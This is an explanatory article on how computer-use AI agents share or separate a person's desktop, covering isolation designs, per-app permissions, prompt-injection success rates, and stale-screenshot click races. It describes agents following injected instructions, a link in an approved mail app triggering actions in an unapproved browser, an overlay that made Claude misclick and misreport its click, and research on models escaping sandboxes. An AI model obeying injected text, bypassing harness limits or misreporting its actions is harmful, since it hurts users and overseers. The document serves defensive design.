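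These risks are smaller for accessibility actions, which are unlikely to disappear because they use interfaces that Apple and Microsoft document and that screen readers need. An agent that works mostly through named controls would probably have few problems after an update, while one that clicks by coordinates in Chrome is at much greater risk. Maria loses some convenience if the driver fails by refusing an action, but she loses control of her keyboard mid-sentence if it switches to the foreground without asking.

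But accessibility actions only work if an app describes its controls properly, and many don't. According to the Hermes manual, the accessibility trees of Apple's Logic and Final Cut, and of some games, are sparse or empty. Even a full tree can be awkward to use. MacStories found that the useful element may sit 20 levels deep in a long text.

For such apps, Cua offers an optional extension that runs on the person's own machine and labels the text, icons and controls in a screenshot. In Cua's measurements, labelling each screenshot took about 2 to 2.5 seconds on macOS and 8 to 9 seconds on Windows.

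An app may ignore the agent's click even when labels help the agent find the right button. Blender (a 3D modelling program), apps made with the Unity game engine and most native games ignore mouse input sent to a single process. Bonacci found that on a Mac they respond only to events from the stream that the physical mouse uses, and only while they are in front. The driver therefore has to bring them to the front, and the pointer jumps.

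Bringing a window to the front for a few milliseconds is nearly harmless for a single click, but the interruptions add up. Suppose the window stays in front for 5 milliseconds and Maria presses a key every 150 milliseconds. Each click then has about a 1 in 30 chance of diverting one of her keystrokes. If the agent needs 300 such clicks to build a model in Blender, about ten of her keystrokes will go to Blender, where single letters are commands, and her pointer will jump 300 times. Cua recommends using the foreground method while nobody is at the machine. For an app like Blender, Maria is therefore better off giving the agent an announced turn or a desktop of its own.

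## Third view: the agent gets a desktop of its own

Blender causes far less trouble in a separate desktop session. The agent has its own pointer and focus there, so it can keep Blender in front for hours and send it ordinary clicks and keystrokes while Maria's typing still goes to her email. This is still foreground control, but on a desktop nobody else is using, so the agent doesn't need SkyLight or the off-screen click that Chromium otherwise requires.

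In principle, this design works with about as many apps as taking turns does, and leaves the person about as free to use the computer as background windows do. Its main drawback is that the agent usually starts on a desktop without the person's open work.

A separate desktop also makes a security boundary possible. An agent on Maria's desktop usually runs under her account, so Windows lets it open every file she can open. If the agent's session belongs to a different account, Windows can block its access to a file regardless of the model's output or any prompt injection. According to Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026), separate sessions also reduce the risk of faked windows, injected input and data leaks between sessions.

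### A second desktop inside a window

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *UFO²*, describe a Windows agent system that puts the agent's desktop in a window on the person's own screen. They call this picture-in-picture, and it works like this:

1. The software opens a Remote Desktop connection from the PC back to itself. Remote Desktop is the Windows feature for using one computer from another.
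2. Windows starts a second session on the same machine. Maria sees it as a window that she can move, resize or minimize.
3. The agent opens its apps in that session. They run under Maria's identity, with her credentials, settings and network access.
4. Windows keeps a separate queue of keyboard and mouse events for each session, so the agent's clicks and changes of focus stay inside the small desktop.
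5. A program on Maria's main desktop sends tasks, clarifications and cancellations to the agent through a named pipe, a channel between two running programs. The agent reports its progress and errors the same way.

Maria can follow the work in a small panel on her main desktop, so she rarely needs to use the window. If she clicks inside it, her input presumably goes to the agent's session, since Remote Desktop normally passes on clicks and typing in its window.

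Separate input queues are an ordinary part of Remote Desktop, so they very likely keep the agent's keystrokes apart from the user's. Zhang and colleagues write that the window adds "minimal system overhead", but they report no measurements of memory, processor time or how responsive the main desktop stays.

In its benchmarks, UFO² attempted 203 tasks on isolated virtual machines and, using OpenAI's o1 model, completed 30.5% of one set and 32.7% of the other. Newer models would probably do much better. Nobody was typing alongside the agent, so the results don't show whether one laptop can handle a person's work and the agent's at the same time. Each action took from several seconds to tens of seconds, and a complex task took one to two minutes, which explains why the researchers wanted the window.

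Running under Maria's identity saves her some setup because the agent's apps already have her credentials, but it also gives the agent all her authority. Zhang and colleagues compare the window to a sandbox and write that failures inside it don't spread to the main desktop. That is believable for a stuck dialog or lost focus, but it can't be true of her files, because a document the agent deletes in the small window is also gone from the main desktop. For such cases, UFO² makes the agent pause and ask before doing anything that matches a user-editable list of risky actions.

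### A Windows account for the agent

In October 2025, Microsoft announced a stricter arrangement for Copilot Actions, an agent that clicks and types in Windows apps. According to Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025), the agent works in Agent Workspace under a standard account without administrator rights and has only a limited view of the user's desktop. Microsoft also promised to defend the workspace under its usual criteria for security boundaries, which implies that it would treat a way across the boundary as a flaw to patch.

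The apps that the agent operates also run under its account. Microsoft's *Preparing for what's next* (November 2025) presents this as a way to tell the agent's actions from the user's, and says administrators can follow them in the ordinary Windows event logs. An investigator can therefore check whether the agent or the user changed a spreadsheet.

If Maria wants an agent to sort her invoices this way, an administrator first has to switch on an experimental setting, which then applies to everyone who uses the PC. The agent can use apps installed for all users but, by default, not apps that Maria installed only for herself. It can also get read and write access to six of her folders: Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos. At first, turning on the setting was enough to make these folders available. According to Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025), newer preview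 builds require Maria's consent and let her choose, for each agent, whether to always allow access, be asked every time or never allow it.

Those six folders hold most of what many people would mind losing, so the boundary protects less than it seems to. It still protects a good deal, because the agent's account has only limited access to the rest of Maria's profile, where browsers normally store cookies and saved passwords.

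Her three choices seem to apply to all six folders at once. If she wants to share only the invoices, she could probably deny access to all six and share the invoices from a different folder, since Microsoft says people can share files with the agent's account as they would with a relative who uses the same PC.

### From Agent Workspace to session containers

Microsoft began releasing Agent Workspace to Windows Insiders, who test early versions of Windows, in November 2025, and its support page describes the feature as an early preview. In June 2026, at its Build developer conference, Microsoft presented the same idea again as part of Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC), a toolkit in which developers specify what an agent may access and the operating system enforces those limits.

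Session isolation, one of the options in MXC, gives the agent a separate account, desktop, clipboard and input devices. But Microsoft said in June that the first release would support only "non-interactive sessions", with more to follow. It didn't define the term, which on Windows usually means that nobody can see and use the session's desktop. That would make it hard for Maria to watch the agent or take over from it.

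Microsoft announced in *Microsoft Execution Containers* on 7 October 2026 that MXC was generally available. Clubic's *Microsoft veut empêcher les agents IA de faire n'importe quoi* and IlSoftware.it's *Windows 11 mette gli agenti AI in sandbox* both describe session containers as suitable for agents that work with graphical apps, and neither lists them among the experimental parts, so developers can probably build on them now. Neither article mentions whether session containers are still limited to non-interactive sessions, so a developer who needs takeover should test this first.

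The tools for managing these containers are less advanced. Companies will "soon" be able to set central rules through Intune, Microsoft's device-management service, but Millward (2026), in *Microsoft's AI-Powered Windows Strategy*, describes those rules as covering process containers, which restrict a program without giving it a desktop. Clubic reports that MXC's logs of refused access also cover only process containers, so for now neither the rules nor the logs cover an agent that needs a desktop.

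A product can also support MXC without giving its agent a desktop of its own. Microsoft's *Build and run agents locally on Windows* describes a coding agent that stays in the user's session and runs only its tool calls and code inside containers. Clubic reports that Codex supports MXC, but Maria can't tell from this whether Codex will still move her pointer.

### Virtual machines and Cloud PCs

Two sessions on one PC share a single copy of Windows. A virtual machine runs its own copy, so an agent that gets past the limits of its account still has to escape the virtual machine. In June, Microsoft cited research on language models' growing ability to escape sandboxes as a reason for its planned micro-VMs, small virtual machines for riskier work. These were still experimental in October. For common tasks, Microsoft considers a separate session more efficient than a full virtual machine such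 as Windows Sandbox, a disposable desktop that runs inside Windows.

A Cloud PC moves the agent off the person's machine. Microsoft introduced Windows 365 for Agents in November 2025 and had made it generally available by June 2026. If an attacker gains control of the agent, the damage should stay within a cloud machine that the company can delete, although any account the agent has logged in to is still exposed. Microsoft says developers can move an agent between a local workspace and the cloud without rewriting its logic. On a Cloud PC, Maria's agent uses none of her laptop's memory and can keep working when she closes the lid.

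*TClone* (Huang, Asch and colleagues, 2026) objects that a cloud desktop requires the user to move her data and app state to a machine the provider controls. A second PC on her desk would avoid that, but the paper considers it expensive, inconvenient and cut off from her real work. It also rejects running the agent directly on her everyday desktop, where a mistake can damage files and settings she needs.

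### Forking a live desktop

TClone is a research system for Linux that copies the desktop as it stands, including the open programs. Huang and colleagues call this forking, after the Linux operation that duplicates a single running program. Forking a whole desktop takes more steps:

1. TClone briefly freezes the original desktop and records which programs are running and how they depend on one another. The length of the pause doesn't depend on how much memory or disk space the desktop uses.
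2. It recreates the programs in a second container.
3. Both desktops go on using the same stored memory until one of them changes something. The side that makes the change then gets a private copy of that piece. Files work in a similar way.
4. Each container runs its own display software, so the new desktop has its own windows, cursor, clipboard and input.
5. The original desktop resumes, and TClone saves a lasting copy to disk in the background.

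The agent then works in the copy. If it makes a mistake, it can go back to an earlier version or discard the copy, and Maria's own desktop doesn't change. An agent can also try several approaches in parallel copies and keep the one that worked.

This is only practical if copying is quick. Huang and colleagues compared TClone with KVM, the virtual-machine system built into Linux, and CRIU, a tool that saves running Linux programs and restores them later. They used two benchmarks, with about 600 tasks in total, on an ordinary desktop computer with 32 GB of memory. TClone copied a desktop up to 4.9 times as fast as KVM and 3.4 times as fast as CRIU. Whole tasks, including waiting for the model, ran up to 1.9 times as fast as with KVM and 1.5 times as fast as with CRIU.

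The difference was larger when many copies existed at once. With 16 copies, CRIU took more than 50 seconds and TClone about 10. TClone used about 9 GB of memory and CRIU roughly 14 GB.

These figures apply to agents that copy the desktop repeatedly during a task. With KVM and CRIU, copying took so long that the model's work made up less than half the total time. An agent that uses one separate desktop for the whole task copies it at most once, so TClone would speed it up much less. The comparison also doesn't show that an agent works faster on a copy than on Maria's real desktop, where it wouldn't have to copy anything.

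Maria couldn't simply install TClone on her Windows laptop. It needs a modified Linux kernel, and her own desktop would also have to run in a container. Containers share one kernel, so they isolate the two desktops less strongly than virtual machines would.

A perfect copy would also give the agent access to every secret on the desktop. TClone therefore restricts each copy according to what an app used when a person operated it. On the OSWorld benchmark, an unrestricted desktop let programs make more than 400 kinds of request to the operating system and open over 100,000 files, but people and agents needed only about a quarter of those kinds of request and a tiny share of the files. The method doesn't cover everything agents do, because they also run scripts and automation tools that a person wouldn't. Huang and colleagues found that system settings and software installation were especially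 hard to cover, and they leave those to separate rules.

Bringing the agent's work back into the original is harder than making the copy. TClone can merge changed files, and the person decides how to handle conflicts and sensitive locations. For a running program, it replaces the program's memory with the agent's version. If Maria has kept typing in that program since the fork, she would presumably lose whatever she hadn't saved.

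Discarding a copy also can't undo anything that has left the machine. If three copies of the desktop each try a different way to order a printer part, Maria may receive three parts. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that TClone can't take back an email or a payment. They suggest restricting a copy's network access, holding outgoing actions until someone has chosen a copy, or asking for approval first. When TClone forks a desktop, it also closes connections to outside servers, because a server can't treat two desktops as the same client. Each copy must then reconnect, which is a convenient time for the harness to apply these limits.

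### What the two desktops still share

On a single PC, the person's desktop and the agent's still share the hardware. Microsoft's known issues for Agent Workspace include a PC that won't go to sleep while Copilot has an active conversation. Shutting down may also bring up a warning that another person is still using the PC and could lose unsaved work, even when no one else is using it. Closing the conversation or quitting Copilot resolves both issues.

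Maria and the agent can also interfere with each other's work in a shared file. If her workbook is in Documents, she can have it open on her desktop while the agent opens it on the agent's desktop. Excel will usually lock the file for whoever opened it first, but in a program without this lock, the last version saved replaces the other. Maria may find this harder to notice than a stray keystroke, because the agent's change doesn't appear on her screen as it happens.

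Even a Cloud PC doesn't prevent collisions in an online account. If Maria logs the agent in to her mailbox, both of them can edit the same draft or answer the same supplier.

But the agent may not be able to do the job without such logins. In Agent Workspace, it can't use the half-written email on Maria's screen, and her browser logins belong to her account. An agent in UFO²'s window has her credentials but not the unsaved changes in her spreadsheet. TClone copies both the open programs and the logins, subject to its restrictions, but only as they were at the time of the fork.

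Each login Maria adds to the agent's desktop also weakens the protection she gained by keeping it separate from her own. For example, she might deny the agent access to her Documents folder but log it into a mailbox that contains most of the same files as attachments.

The results also have to get back to her. In Agent Workspace, the agent can save a file straight into her Documents folder if she has allowed that. From a Cloud PC, somebody has to send the file or set up a synchronized folder. Settings are harder to transfer, because apps usually store them separately for each account. If Maria asks the agent to choose the right microphone in her video-call app, an agent with its own account can change the setting there and leave hers unchanged, so people on her next call still won't hear her.

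## What the agent may see and operate, and for how long

Whichever design Maria chooses, she also has to decide how much of her work the agent can reach. The usual rule in computer security is least privilege, which means giving a program only the access its task needs. For a computer-use agent, this means deciding which apps it may access, whether it may click and type in each one or only look, what else it may use (such as the clipboard or files), and when the permission ends.

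Suppose Maria wants the agent to copy invoice totals from her mail app into a spreadsheet. The agent needs to read the mail app and type in the spreadsheet for perhaps ten minutes. It doesn't need to send email, open her other documents or read whatever she last copied, but most permission systems can't limit its access that narrowly.

### What the operating system grants

The two permissions an agent needs on a Mac, Accessibility and Screen Recording, are much broader than that. An app with both can do practically anything on the computer, according to heise's *OpenAI Codex controls Mac even in locked state*. The permissions stay on until someone switches them off. For the terminal version of Claude Code, Anthropic tells users to check that their terminal app is on the Screen Recording list, so the permission evidently belongs to the terminal. Other programs that Tom runs from the same terminal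 can probably capture the screen too.

Linux has a finer system. On Wayland, a program normally requests this kind of access through a desktop portal, a service that stands between the program and the desktop:

1. The program opens a session and requests the devices it wants to control, such as the keyboard or the pointer.
2. It can also ask to see a whole monitor or a single window.
3. The desktop shows Maria a dialog, in which she chooses what to share or refuses.
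4. The program keeps that access until the session ends. If it asks the desktop to remember her choice, the permission can last while the program is running or until she revokes it.

A portal can therefore let an agent watch one window without controlling anything. But it doesn't restrict the agent's typing to that window. If Maria shares her mail window and the keyboard, the agent types into whichever window has focus. Portal support also varies between desktops, and on the older X11 system, programs can generally read the screen and send input without asking for permission. So even on Linux, the harness has to decide which apps the agent may operate.

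### Claude's prompts and levels of control

The first time Claude needs an app in a session, Maria can allow it for that session or deny it. The prompt in the terminal version also lists any extra access Claude requests, such as to the clipboard. If Claude requests several apps together, she can approve them all at once.

Claude's access to an approved app depends on the type of app. In a browser, it can only look. In terminals and code editors, it can click and scroll but can't type or use keyboard shortcuts. In nearly everything else, it has full control. Anthropic doesn't let people change these access levels.

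The levels are partly meant to steer Claude towards the browser extension and shell commands, which it should try first. But they don't suit Maria's job, because her mail app falls under "everything else", so an agent that only has to read invoices can also send, forward and delete messages.

The prompt shows an extra warning for some apps. It describes terminals and code editors as "equivalent to shell access", and Finder, the Mac's file manager, as able to read or write any file. The shell warning applies even though Claude can't type in these apps, because code editors usually have a Run button and Claude Code can edit the file that the button runs.

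Approvals last for the whole session. If Tom approves an app on Monday and leaves his terminal session open overnight, Claude can still use the app on Tuesday. But approvals expire after 30 minutes in Claude Code sessions that Dispatch starts. The shorter limit makes sense because the person may be away from the screen, though a two-hour job that uses one app throughout could need four approvals.

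Maria can also put apps on a blocklist, and Claude's requests to use them then fail without prompting her. In late October 2026, the terminal version didn't yet have this list.

Anthropic's documents contain different rules for trading apps. The Claude Code manual listed them as view-only in June 2026 and still did in late October. The help article for Cowork, as it stood on 14 November, describes investment, trading and cryptocurrency apps as blocked by default. The help article is newer and also covers Claude Code in the desktop app, so its rule is probably the current one. "By default" suggests that a person can lift the block, and Claude may then get view-only access, but Anthropic doesn't explain this. Claude can't press "Buy" in a trading app under either rule, but with view-only access it can read the user's balance.

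### Codex and OpenWork

Codex also asks before it uses an app, but its prompt includes an "Always allow" option, which Claude's lacks. If Maria chooses it, Codex can use the app in later tasks without asking, until she removes the app from a list in the settings. OpenAI doesn't describe a view-only or click-only level for Codex, but Codex may also ask before a sensitive or disruptive action.

OpenAI doesn't let Codex operate terminal apps or its own app at all, because doing so could bypass its security policies. If Codex could click through its own settings, for example, it could add apps to the "Always allow" list. Codex also can't log in as an administrator or approve the computer's security and privacy prompts.

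OpenAI has since merged Codex into the ChatGPT desktop app, where people can still remove access under "Always-allowed apps", according to OpenAI's *Using your computer and browser*. The desktop app also has a switch that lets ChatGPT control any app on the computer. When Barry Collins tried it for TechFinitive's *Should you hand control of your computer to ChatGPT Work?*, ChatGPT still asked before it acted in an app. macOS separately asked him whether ChatGPT could control Keynote, Apple's presentation program, so macOS does set some limits app by app. That prompt was presumably for the macOS permission to send scripted commands to other apps, which doesn't cover ordinary clicks.

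According to OpenAI's *Manage browser and computer use in your Enterprise workspace*, an ordinary website approval can last for one turn or one conversation. Company administrators can decide whether employees may save "Always allow" approvals, and employees can't override a restriction.

OpenWork, a desktop AI app with a preview of computer use for the Mac, comes closest to the grant Maria needs. OpenWork's *Work in desktop apps* describes an approval window that names the app and the task. The person picks a window and one of three levels:

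- reading text and taking screenshots, with no clicks or typing
- using the controls in the accessibility tree, which leaves the person's pointer free
- using the mouse and keyboard while the window is in front

An approval covers one session and lasts up to 15 minutes, and OpenWork can't save it for later. Maria could give the agent read-only access to her mail, but it would have to ask again before working in the spreadsheet. Her ten-minute job would therefore take at least two approvals, and more if the agent went back and forth between the apps.

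### What screenshots expose

Anthropic warns that Claude can see anything visible on the screen or in approved apps, including other people's private information. When Claude looks at one invoice in Maria's mail app, the screenshot may also contain the senders and subjects of thirty other messages. Her computer usually sends the screenshot to the company's servers, where the model runs.

Masking can remove some of this. OpenWork captures only the selected window and hides standard password fields if the app has marked them correctly. It can't recognise every custom field, and masking passwords doesn't hide a salary in a spreadsheet. Anthropic and OpenAI both advise people to close sensitive apps beforehand, which helps only if Maria remembers what she has open.

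An agent with view-only access to an app can still move information out of it. For example, an agent that can read a browser page and type in a mail app can put the page's contents into an email. Any prompt injection on the page can also reach the model, because the agent reads the page even though it can't click anything there.

### A link in an approved mail app

An agent can also affect an app that it has no permission to see. Anthropic's example of a link in an email app would work like this for Maria:

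1. She has approved her mail app but not Chrome.
2. Claude clicks a link in a message. The click lands in the mail app, so the harness allows it.
3. The mail app asks the operating system to open the address, and the system passes it to Chrome.
4. Chrome loads the page with Maria's logins.
5. The harness keeps the Chrome window out of Claude's view, but the page is already open.

This hardly matters if the link leads to a news article, but some links accept a meeting or approve an expense claim as soon as the page loads. Claude would then have completed the action in an app it wasn't allowed to use, without being able to see the result.

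This can happen without anyone attacking the harness. A per-app limit controls where the agent's clicks land, but the approved app can then start other programs by itself. Anthropic acknowledges that its blocklist has the same gap, since Claude can affect a denied app through an allowed one. A harness could require approval before Claude follows a link out of an approved app. Anthropic also advises developers to limit internet access to a list of approved domains. If that limit covered Chrome, it would stop Chrome from loading the page, but on a computer Maria also uses, it could block her own browsing.

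### How often prompt injection succeeds

These gaps put Maria at greater risk if a stranger can influence what the agent clicks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes prompt injection as particularly difficult to defend against because the instructions arrive in content that neither the user nor the developer controls. A supplier's invoice is one example.

Measured success rates for attacks vary widely, mostly because the tests differ. *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (Saban, 2026) reports the lowest rate, using a benchmark of 793 runs built from 24 multi-step web tasks and 56 handwritten attack templates. None of 140 multi-step attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 succeeded, though with a sample of that size, the true rate for these attacks could still be as high as 2.6%.

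Earlier papers had reported rates of 42–98%. Saban points out that these figures mostly come from retired models and from the weakest model in each test. He also thinks much of the difference comes from the wording of the attacks, which the earlier researchers had optimized by machine. His own result is therefore weak evidence about attackers who keep adapting to the agent.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition in which attackers could adapt their attacks. The 464 participants made more than 271,000 attempts against 13 models in tool use, coding and computer use. An attempt counted as a success only if the agent took the harmful action and met a requirement for concealing it. About 3% of attempts (8,648) succeeded, and the rate for individual models ranged from 0.5% to 8.5%. Participants could see the agent's whole conversation,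 which a real attacker usually can't. But even the lowest rate is one success in 200 attempts, and a real attacker can also try many times.

*Conartist* (2026) reports a much higher figure, a 66.67% success rate for automated attacks that adapt over several attempts in a screen-based scenario set on Reddit. An earlier method succeeded 37.5% of the time. The sample may have been small, since both percentages could come from only 24 cases.

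How well a model resists attacks also seems to depend on the type of work. The models that resisted every multi-step web attack in Saban's test were compromised up to 100% of the time on a benchmark for coding agents, which placed the attacks in skills (sets of instructions an agent loads for a task). He concludes that companies have hardened their models mainly for the browser, where most of the attacks have been. If he's right, good results on web pages may not carry over to Maria's mail app or to an accounting program.

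Vague requests may also increase the risk. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested agents that call software tools directly rather than using a screen. In its banking tasks, attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash with no added defence succeeded 66.7% of the time when the user left the choice of action most open, and 13.9% when the request was fully specified. The model is old and the groups were small, but the other task sets showed the same general pattern. These results give some support to Anthropic's advice to write specific prompts. "Copy the total from each of these five invoices into column B" is probably safer than "deal with my invoices".

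A per-app limit doesn't lower any of these rates, because the attack arrives in an app the agent is allowed to read. It can only limit the damage. If a message in Maria's inbox takes control of the agent, the limit should keep the agent out of her accounting program. It won't protect her mail, because Claude has full control of the mail app and can forward any message in it. App limits work best when the hostile text and the valuable data are in different apps, but an email app often contains both.

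### Why the limits belong outside the model

A limit that exists only in the model's instructions can fail when it's needed. Prompt injection changes which action the model chooses, so it can override the user's instruction to stay out of the mail app. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude will sometimes follow commands in a web page or image even when they conflict with the user's instructions. Code in the harness that rejects every click outside the spreadsheet doesn't read the page, so injected instructions can't change what it blocks.

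Anthropic trains Claude to avoid stock trading and entering sensitive data, but tells people not to treat this training as a substitute for blocking an app. It also uses classifiers, programs that scan screenshots for likely prompt injections. When a classifier flags something in a developer's application, it steers Claude to check whether the instruction came from the user. This protection depends on the classifier noticing the attack and on Claude's judgement afterwards.

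Filters can also prevent an agent from completing ordinary tasks. *AutoDojo* added a filter named PIGuard to an agent based on DeepSeek-v4-Pro. The filter stopped all of the fixed attacks, which had succeeded less than 10% of the time without it, but the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed fell from 89.5% to 54.4%. Adaptive attacks still succeeded 8.2% of the time. A rule that keeps the agent out of the accounting program doesn't interfere with Maria's task if the task never needs that program, and it works regardless of how an attack is worded.

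Claude can return several actions in one batch, so Anthropic tells developers who want a person to confirm important steps to have the harness check before each action. Otherwise, one approval for a whole batch could cover opening a message, addressing it and sending it.

If a harness runs under Maria's account and the agent can also run commands as Maria, the agent may be able to edit the harness's settings. A limit is harder to change if an administrator sets it or if the operating system enforces it on a separate agent account.

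### Too many prompts or too few

Every narrow limit requires someone to approve exceptions. People who see many prompts may start to approve them without reading, a problem known as approval fatigue. Collins, writing for TechFinitive, found that ChatGPT's default settings asked "to an almost irritating level" and removed much of the convenience of automation. He still found the prompts reassuring, and he would allow "any app" only for a particular job and then switch that setting off.

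Fatigue is plausible when harmful requests are rare. If Maria sees 40 prompts a working day and one request a month is harmful, she approves about 800 harmless requests for every harmful one that appears. At four prompts a day, she approves about 80 and is more likely to notice the harmful one, though she could still miss it.

Broad standing permissions avoid the fatigue by removing the check. TechFinitive reports that a bug made Codex delete the user's home folder on some Macs when it was trying to define a temporary folder. OpenAI said the bug affected only people who had turned on "full access", which lets the agent edit files and run commands without approval. That setting covers much more than screen control, but the incident shows that prompts can protect people from an agent's mistakes as well as from attacks.

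Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* describes an intermediate option, an automatic mode that asks less often while safety checks run in the background, though some websites still require approval for every action. For desktop apps, "Always allow" seems reasonable for a calculator but unwise for a mail app. A sensible compromise would be to ask once per app for each task, let the approval expire when the task ends, and ask again before the agent sends, pays or deletes anything. Maria's invoice job would then need two prompts.

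A controlled experiment would be a better guide to how often an agent should ask permission than one reviewer's irritation. Researchers could give several groups the same few weeks of real work with an agent. Some groups would have to approve every action, others every app, and others only apps not on an "Always allow" list. The researchers would plant a few requests that a careful person should refuse, such as a request to open the password manager while the agent is sorting invoices. They would count how many of these each group approved and assess how much damage the agent could have done with the access it got. If the people who saw the most prompts approved most of the planted requests, the extra prompts would be doing little good. If they refused nearly all of them, while agents with standing permissions went ahead unchecked, the extra prompts would be worth the irritation.

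## What happens when person and agent act at once

Even when Maria has approved the right apps, she and the agent can act at the same time. *Large Language Model-Brained GUI Agents* (2024), a survey of agents that work through graphical interfaces, warns that a user can disrupt the agent's run by moving the mouse, changing a window or editing a field. The agent can disrupt her work in the same ways, so the harness needs a rule for which of them yields.

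### Collisions over the keys, the pointer and the clipboard

Maria has already had one collision with the agent, when the words of her email ended up in cell B7. The pointer causes similar trouble during a drag. Suppose the agent is dragging a file to a folder named Invoices. If Maria nudges the mouse just before the agent releases the button, the file goes into a neighbouring folder. If Maria is dragging a file when the agent clicks, the button release at the end of the click may drop her file wherever the pointer is. A harness can reduce the risk by performing the whole drag in one go, rather than holding the button down for several seconds while the model looks at a new screenshot.

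Modifier keys such as Ctrl and Shift change what other keys and clicks do while they are held down. For a Ctrl+click, OpenAI tells developers to hold the key for the duration of the mouse action and then release it. If Maria types a "w" while the agent is holding Ctrl, a browser on Windows closes her tab. Her keys can also change what the agent's clicks do. If she is holding Shift to type a capital letter when the agent clicks a spreadsheet cell, the spreadsheet selects every cell between the old position and the new one. If both of them are holding Ctrl, the harness may release it for both, and Maria's Ctrl+C becomes a plain "c" that replaces the text she meant to copy.

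Sharing the clipboard can cause problems for the agent as well as Maria. If the agent copies a figure and Maria copies a password before the agent pastes, the password goes into the spreadsheet, and then to the company that runs the model with the next screenshot. A harness could save Maria's clipboard beforehand and restore it afterwards, but that would overwrite anything she copied in between. Setting the cell's value directly, without the clipboard, is safer where the app allows it.

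Background input avoids most problems with focus, pointer and modifiers, though an app that checks the keyboard's actual state can still detect that Maria is holding Shift. She and the agent also still share a clipboard. A separate desktop session normally has its own clipboard too, unless software syncs the two. No design prevents the screen from changing after the agent has looked at it.

### Acting on an old picture

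An agent uses a screenshot to decide where to click, then clicks some seconds later. If a window has moved in the meantime, the click lands on whatever is now at that spot. Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use gap, a term they first used for programs that check a file and then open it after someone has swapped it.

*Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents* (Xu, 2026) reports that the gap between observing the screen and acting averaged 6.51 seconds, and ranged from 3.18 to 13.23, across ten desktop tasks with Claude Opus 4.6. Ten tasks is a small sample and newer models may answer faster, but the gap will probably remain as long as models need seconds to think.

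Xu studied the gap as a security problem, in which a hostile program on the same desktop changes the screen. In one test, the program put its own window over an "order" button one second after the screenshot. Claude clicked that window in all 45 trials and reported that it had clicked the button. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, did so in 57.8% of trials and Alibaba's Qwen3.6-plus in none. These rates were lower only because those models aimed slightly off the spot that the window covered. If Maria accidentally drags a window over the button between the screenshot and the click, the agent's click misses in the same way.

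When an agent runs actions in batches, the gap between the screenshot and each later action grows. If each action takes half a second, the sixth starts 2.5 seconds after the first but is based on the same screenshot.

### How likely a change is

Suppose Maria rearranges her windows four times a minute, at random moments, and 5 seconds pass between the agent's screenshot and its click. Four times a minute is once every 15 seconds on average, so the expected number of changes in 5 seconds is 5/15, or 1/3. The chance of at least one change is then

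1 − e^(−1/3) ≈ 0.28

or about 28% for each click. Now suppose the harness looks at the screen again 0.1 seconds before the click and calls the click off if anything has changed. A change can then slip through only in that last tenth of a second, and the chance of one falls to 1 − e^(−0.1/15), or about 0.7%.

Without the check, the agent would make eight or nine clicks in a 30-click task based on an outdated screenshot. With the check, the chance of it making at least one such click is about 18%. The check slows the task because the agent has to look at the screen and decide what to do again each time the harness cancels a click. This adds about 12 rounds, or roughly a minute.

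The calculation assumes that changes are independent and equally likely at any moment, that every change matters, and that the check catches all of them. The second assumption is the most pessimistic, since the 28% drops to about 3% if only one rearrangement in ten affects the agent's target. People also tend to move windows in bursts, so a harness should wait for the screen to settle after detecting a change.

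Four times a minute is probably high as well. In *Sidekick* (Chang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), 30 people solved arithmetic problems while an agent filled in a spreadsheet. Participants switched between the two tasks about 12 or 13 times in eight minutes, or roughly 1.5 times a minute. At that rate, the chance of a switch within 5 seconds is about 12%. But notifications and late-loading pages change the screen even when Maria does nothing.

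### What a second look catches

Xu built and tested such a check. Just before each click, the software takes a fresh screenshot and makes three comparisons:

- It compares a square of 160 by 160 pixels around the click point with the same square in the old screenshot.
- It calls off the click if more than 0.2% of the pixels elsewhere on the screen have changed noticeably.
- It looks for new windows with words such as "security" or "alert" in their titles.

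In Xu's tests with Claude, the check caught all 180 visible changes and took less than 0.1 seconds each time. It can't catch a change that leaves the picture identical. When a hostile program changed what a web page's button did but not how it looked, the check stopped only 1 of 45 clicks, and it stopped that one only because of an unrelated flicker in the browser.

In 30 runs without an attacker, the check never cancelled a click by mistake. But Xu set the thresholds on a clean desktop that nobody was using. On a 1920 by 1080 screen, 0.2% is about 4,100 pixels, or a square of 64 by 64. If Maria scrolls through her email in a visible window, she changes far more than that, and the harness cancels the agent's click even though the spreadsheet hasn't changed. The agent might get little done while she's working. On a shared desktop, it would make more sense to compare only the agent's target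 window and, for a real mouse click, whatever lies under the pointer.

A batch of actions needs more care, because the agent's first click may change the screen. The harness would have to take a new reference screenshot after each action, or it would attribute the agent's changes to Maria.

In *Atomicity for Agents*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found the same gap in web browsers. They tested ten open-source agents on nine pages they built and five real websites. Some pages moved or covered a button after the agent had looked, some changed a value such as a price, and some let a login code expire. All ten agents failed on at least one kind of change.

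Three of the agents select an element of the page, such as a link, instead of a point on the screen. They withstood every layout change but failed when a value changed. In one case, the agent was supposed to buy a ticket if it cost no more than $600, and the price rose from $500 to $700 while the model was processing. Background agents that press named controls may fail in the same way. If Maria corrects an invoice from 1450 to 1540 while the agent is working out its next step, the agent can type the old figure into the correct cell.

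Jiang and colleagues tested a defence that recorded every relevant change to the page during the model's thinking time and cancelled the action if there had been any. They ran each of the 14 cases ten times. Every case produced a failure without the defence, and none did with it. Telling the model in its prompt to watch for changes didn't help. The defence still left a gap of about 0.13 seconds between the check and the action.

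The result is a little less impressive than it sounds because cancelling an action counts as success, even if the agent never buys the ticket. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that advertisements and other harmless updates can cause needless interruptions. They would like browsers to accept an action with a condition attached, such as "click this button if it's still here and unchanged", and to check the condition and act in one step. That would eliminate the gap between the check and the action for the actions it covers. Desktop apps would need something similar from the operating system.

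### Who gives way

Checking the screen a second time reduces misplaced clicks, but developers still need a rule for whether Maria or the agent should wait. They have several to choose from.

A harness can block the person's input, as office automation software does with the Windows function BlockInput. This keeps the person and the agent from using the keyboard and pointer at the same time, but it also takes away the person's control of their own computer. A notification can still appear under the agent's pointer.

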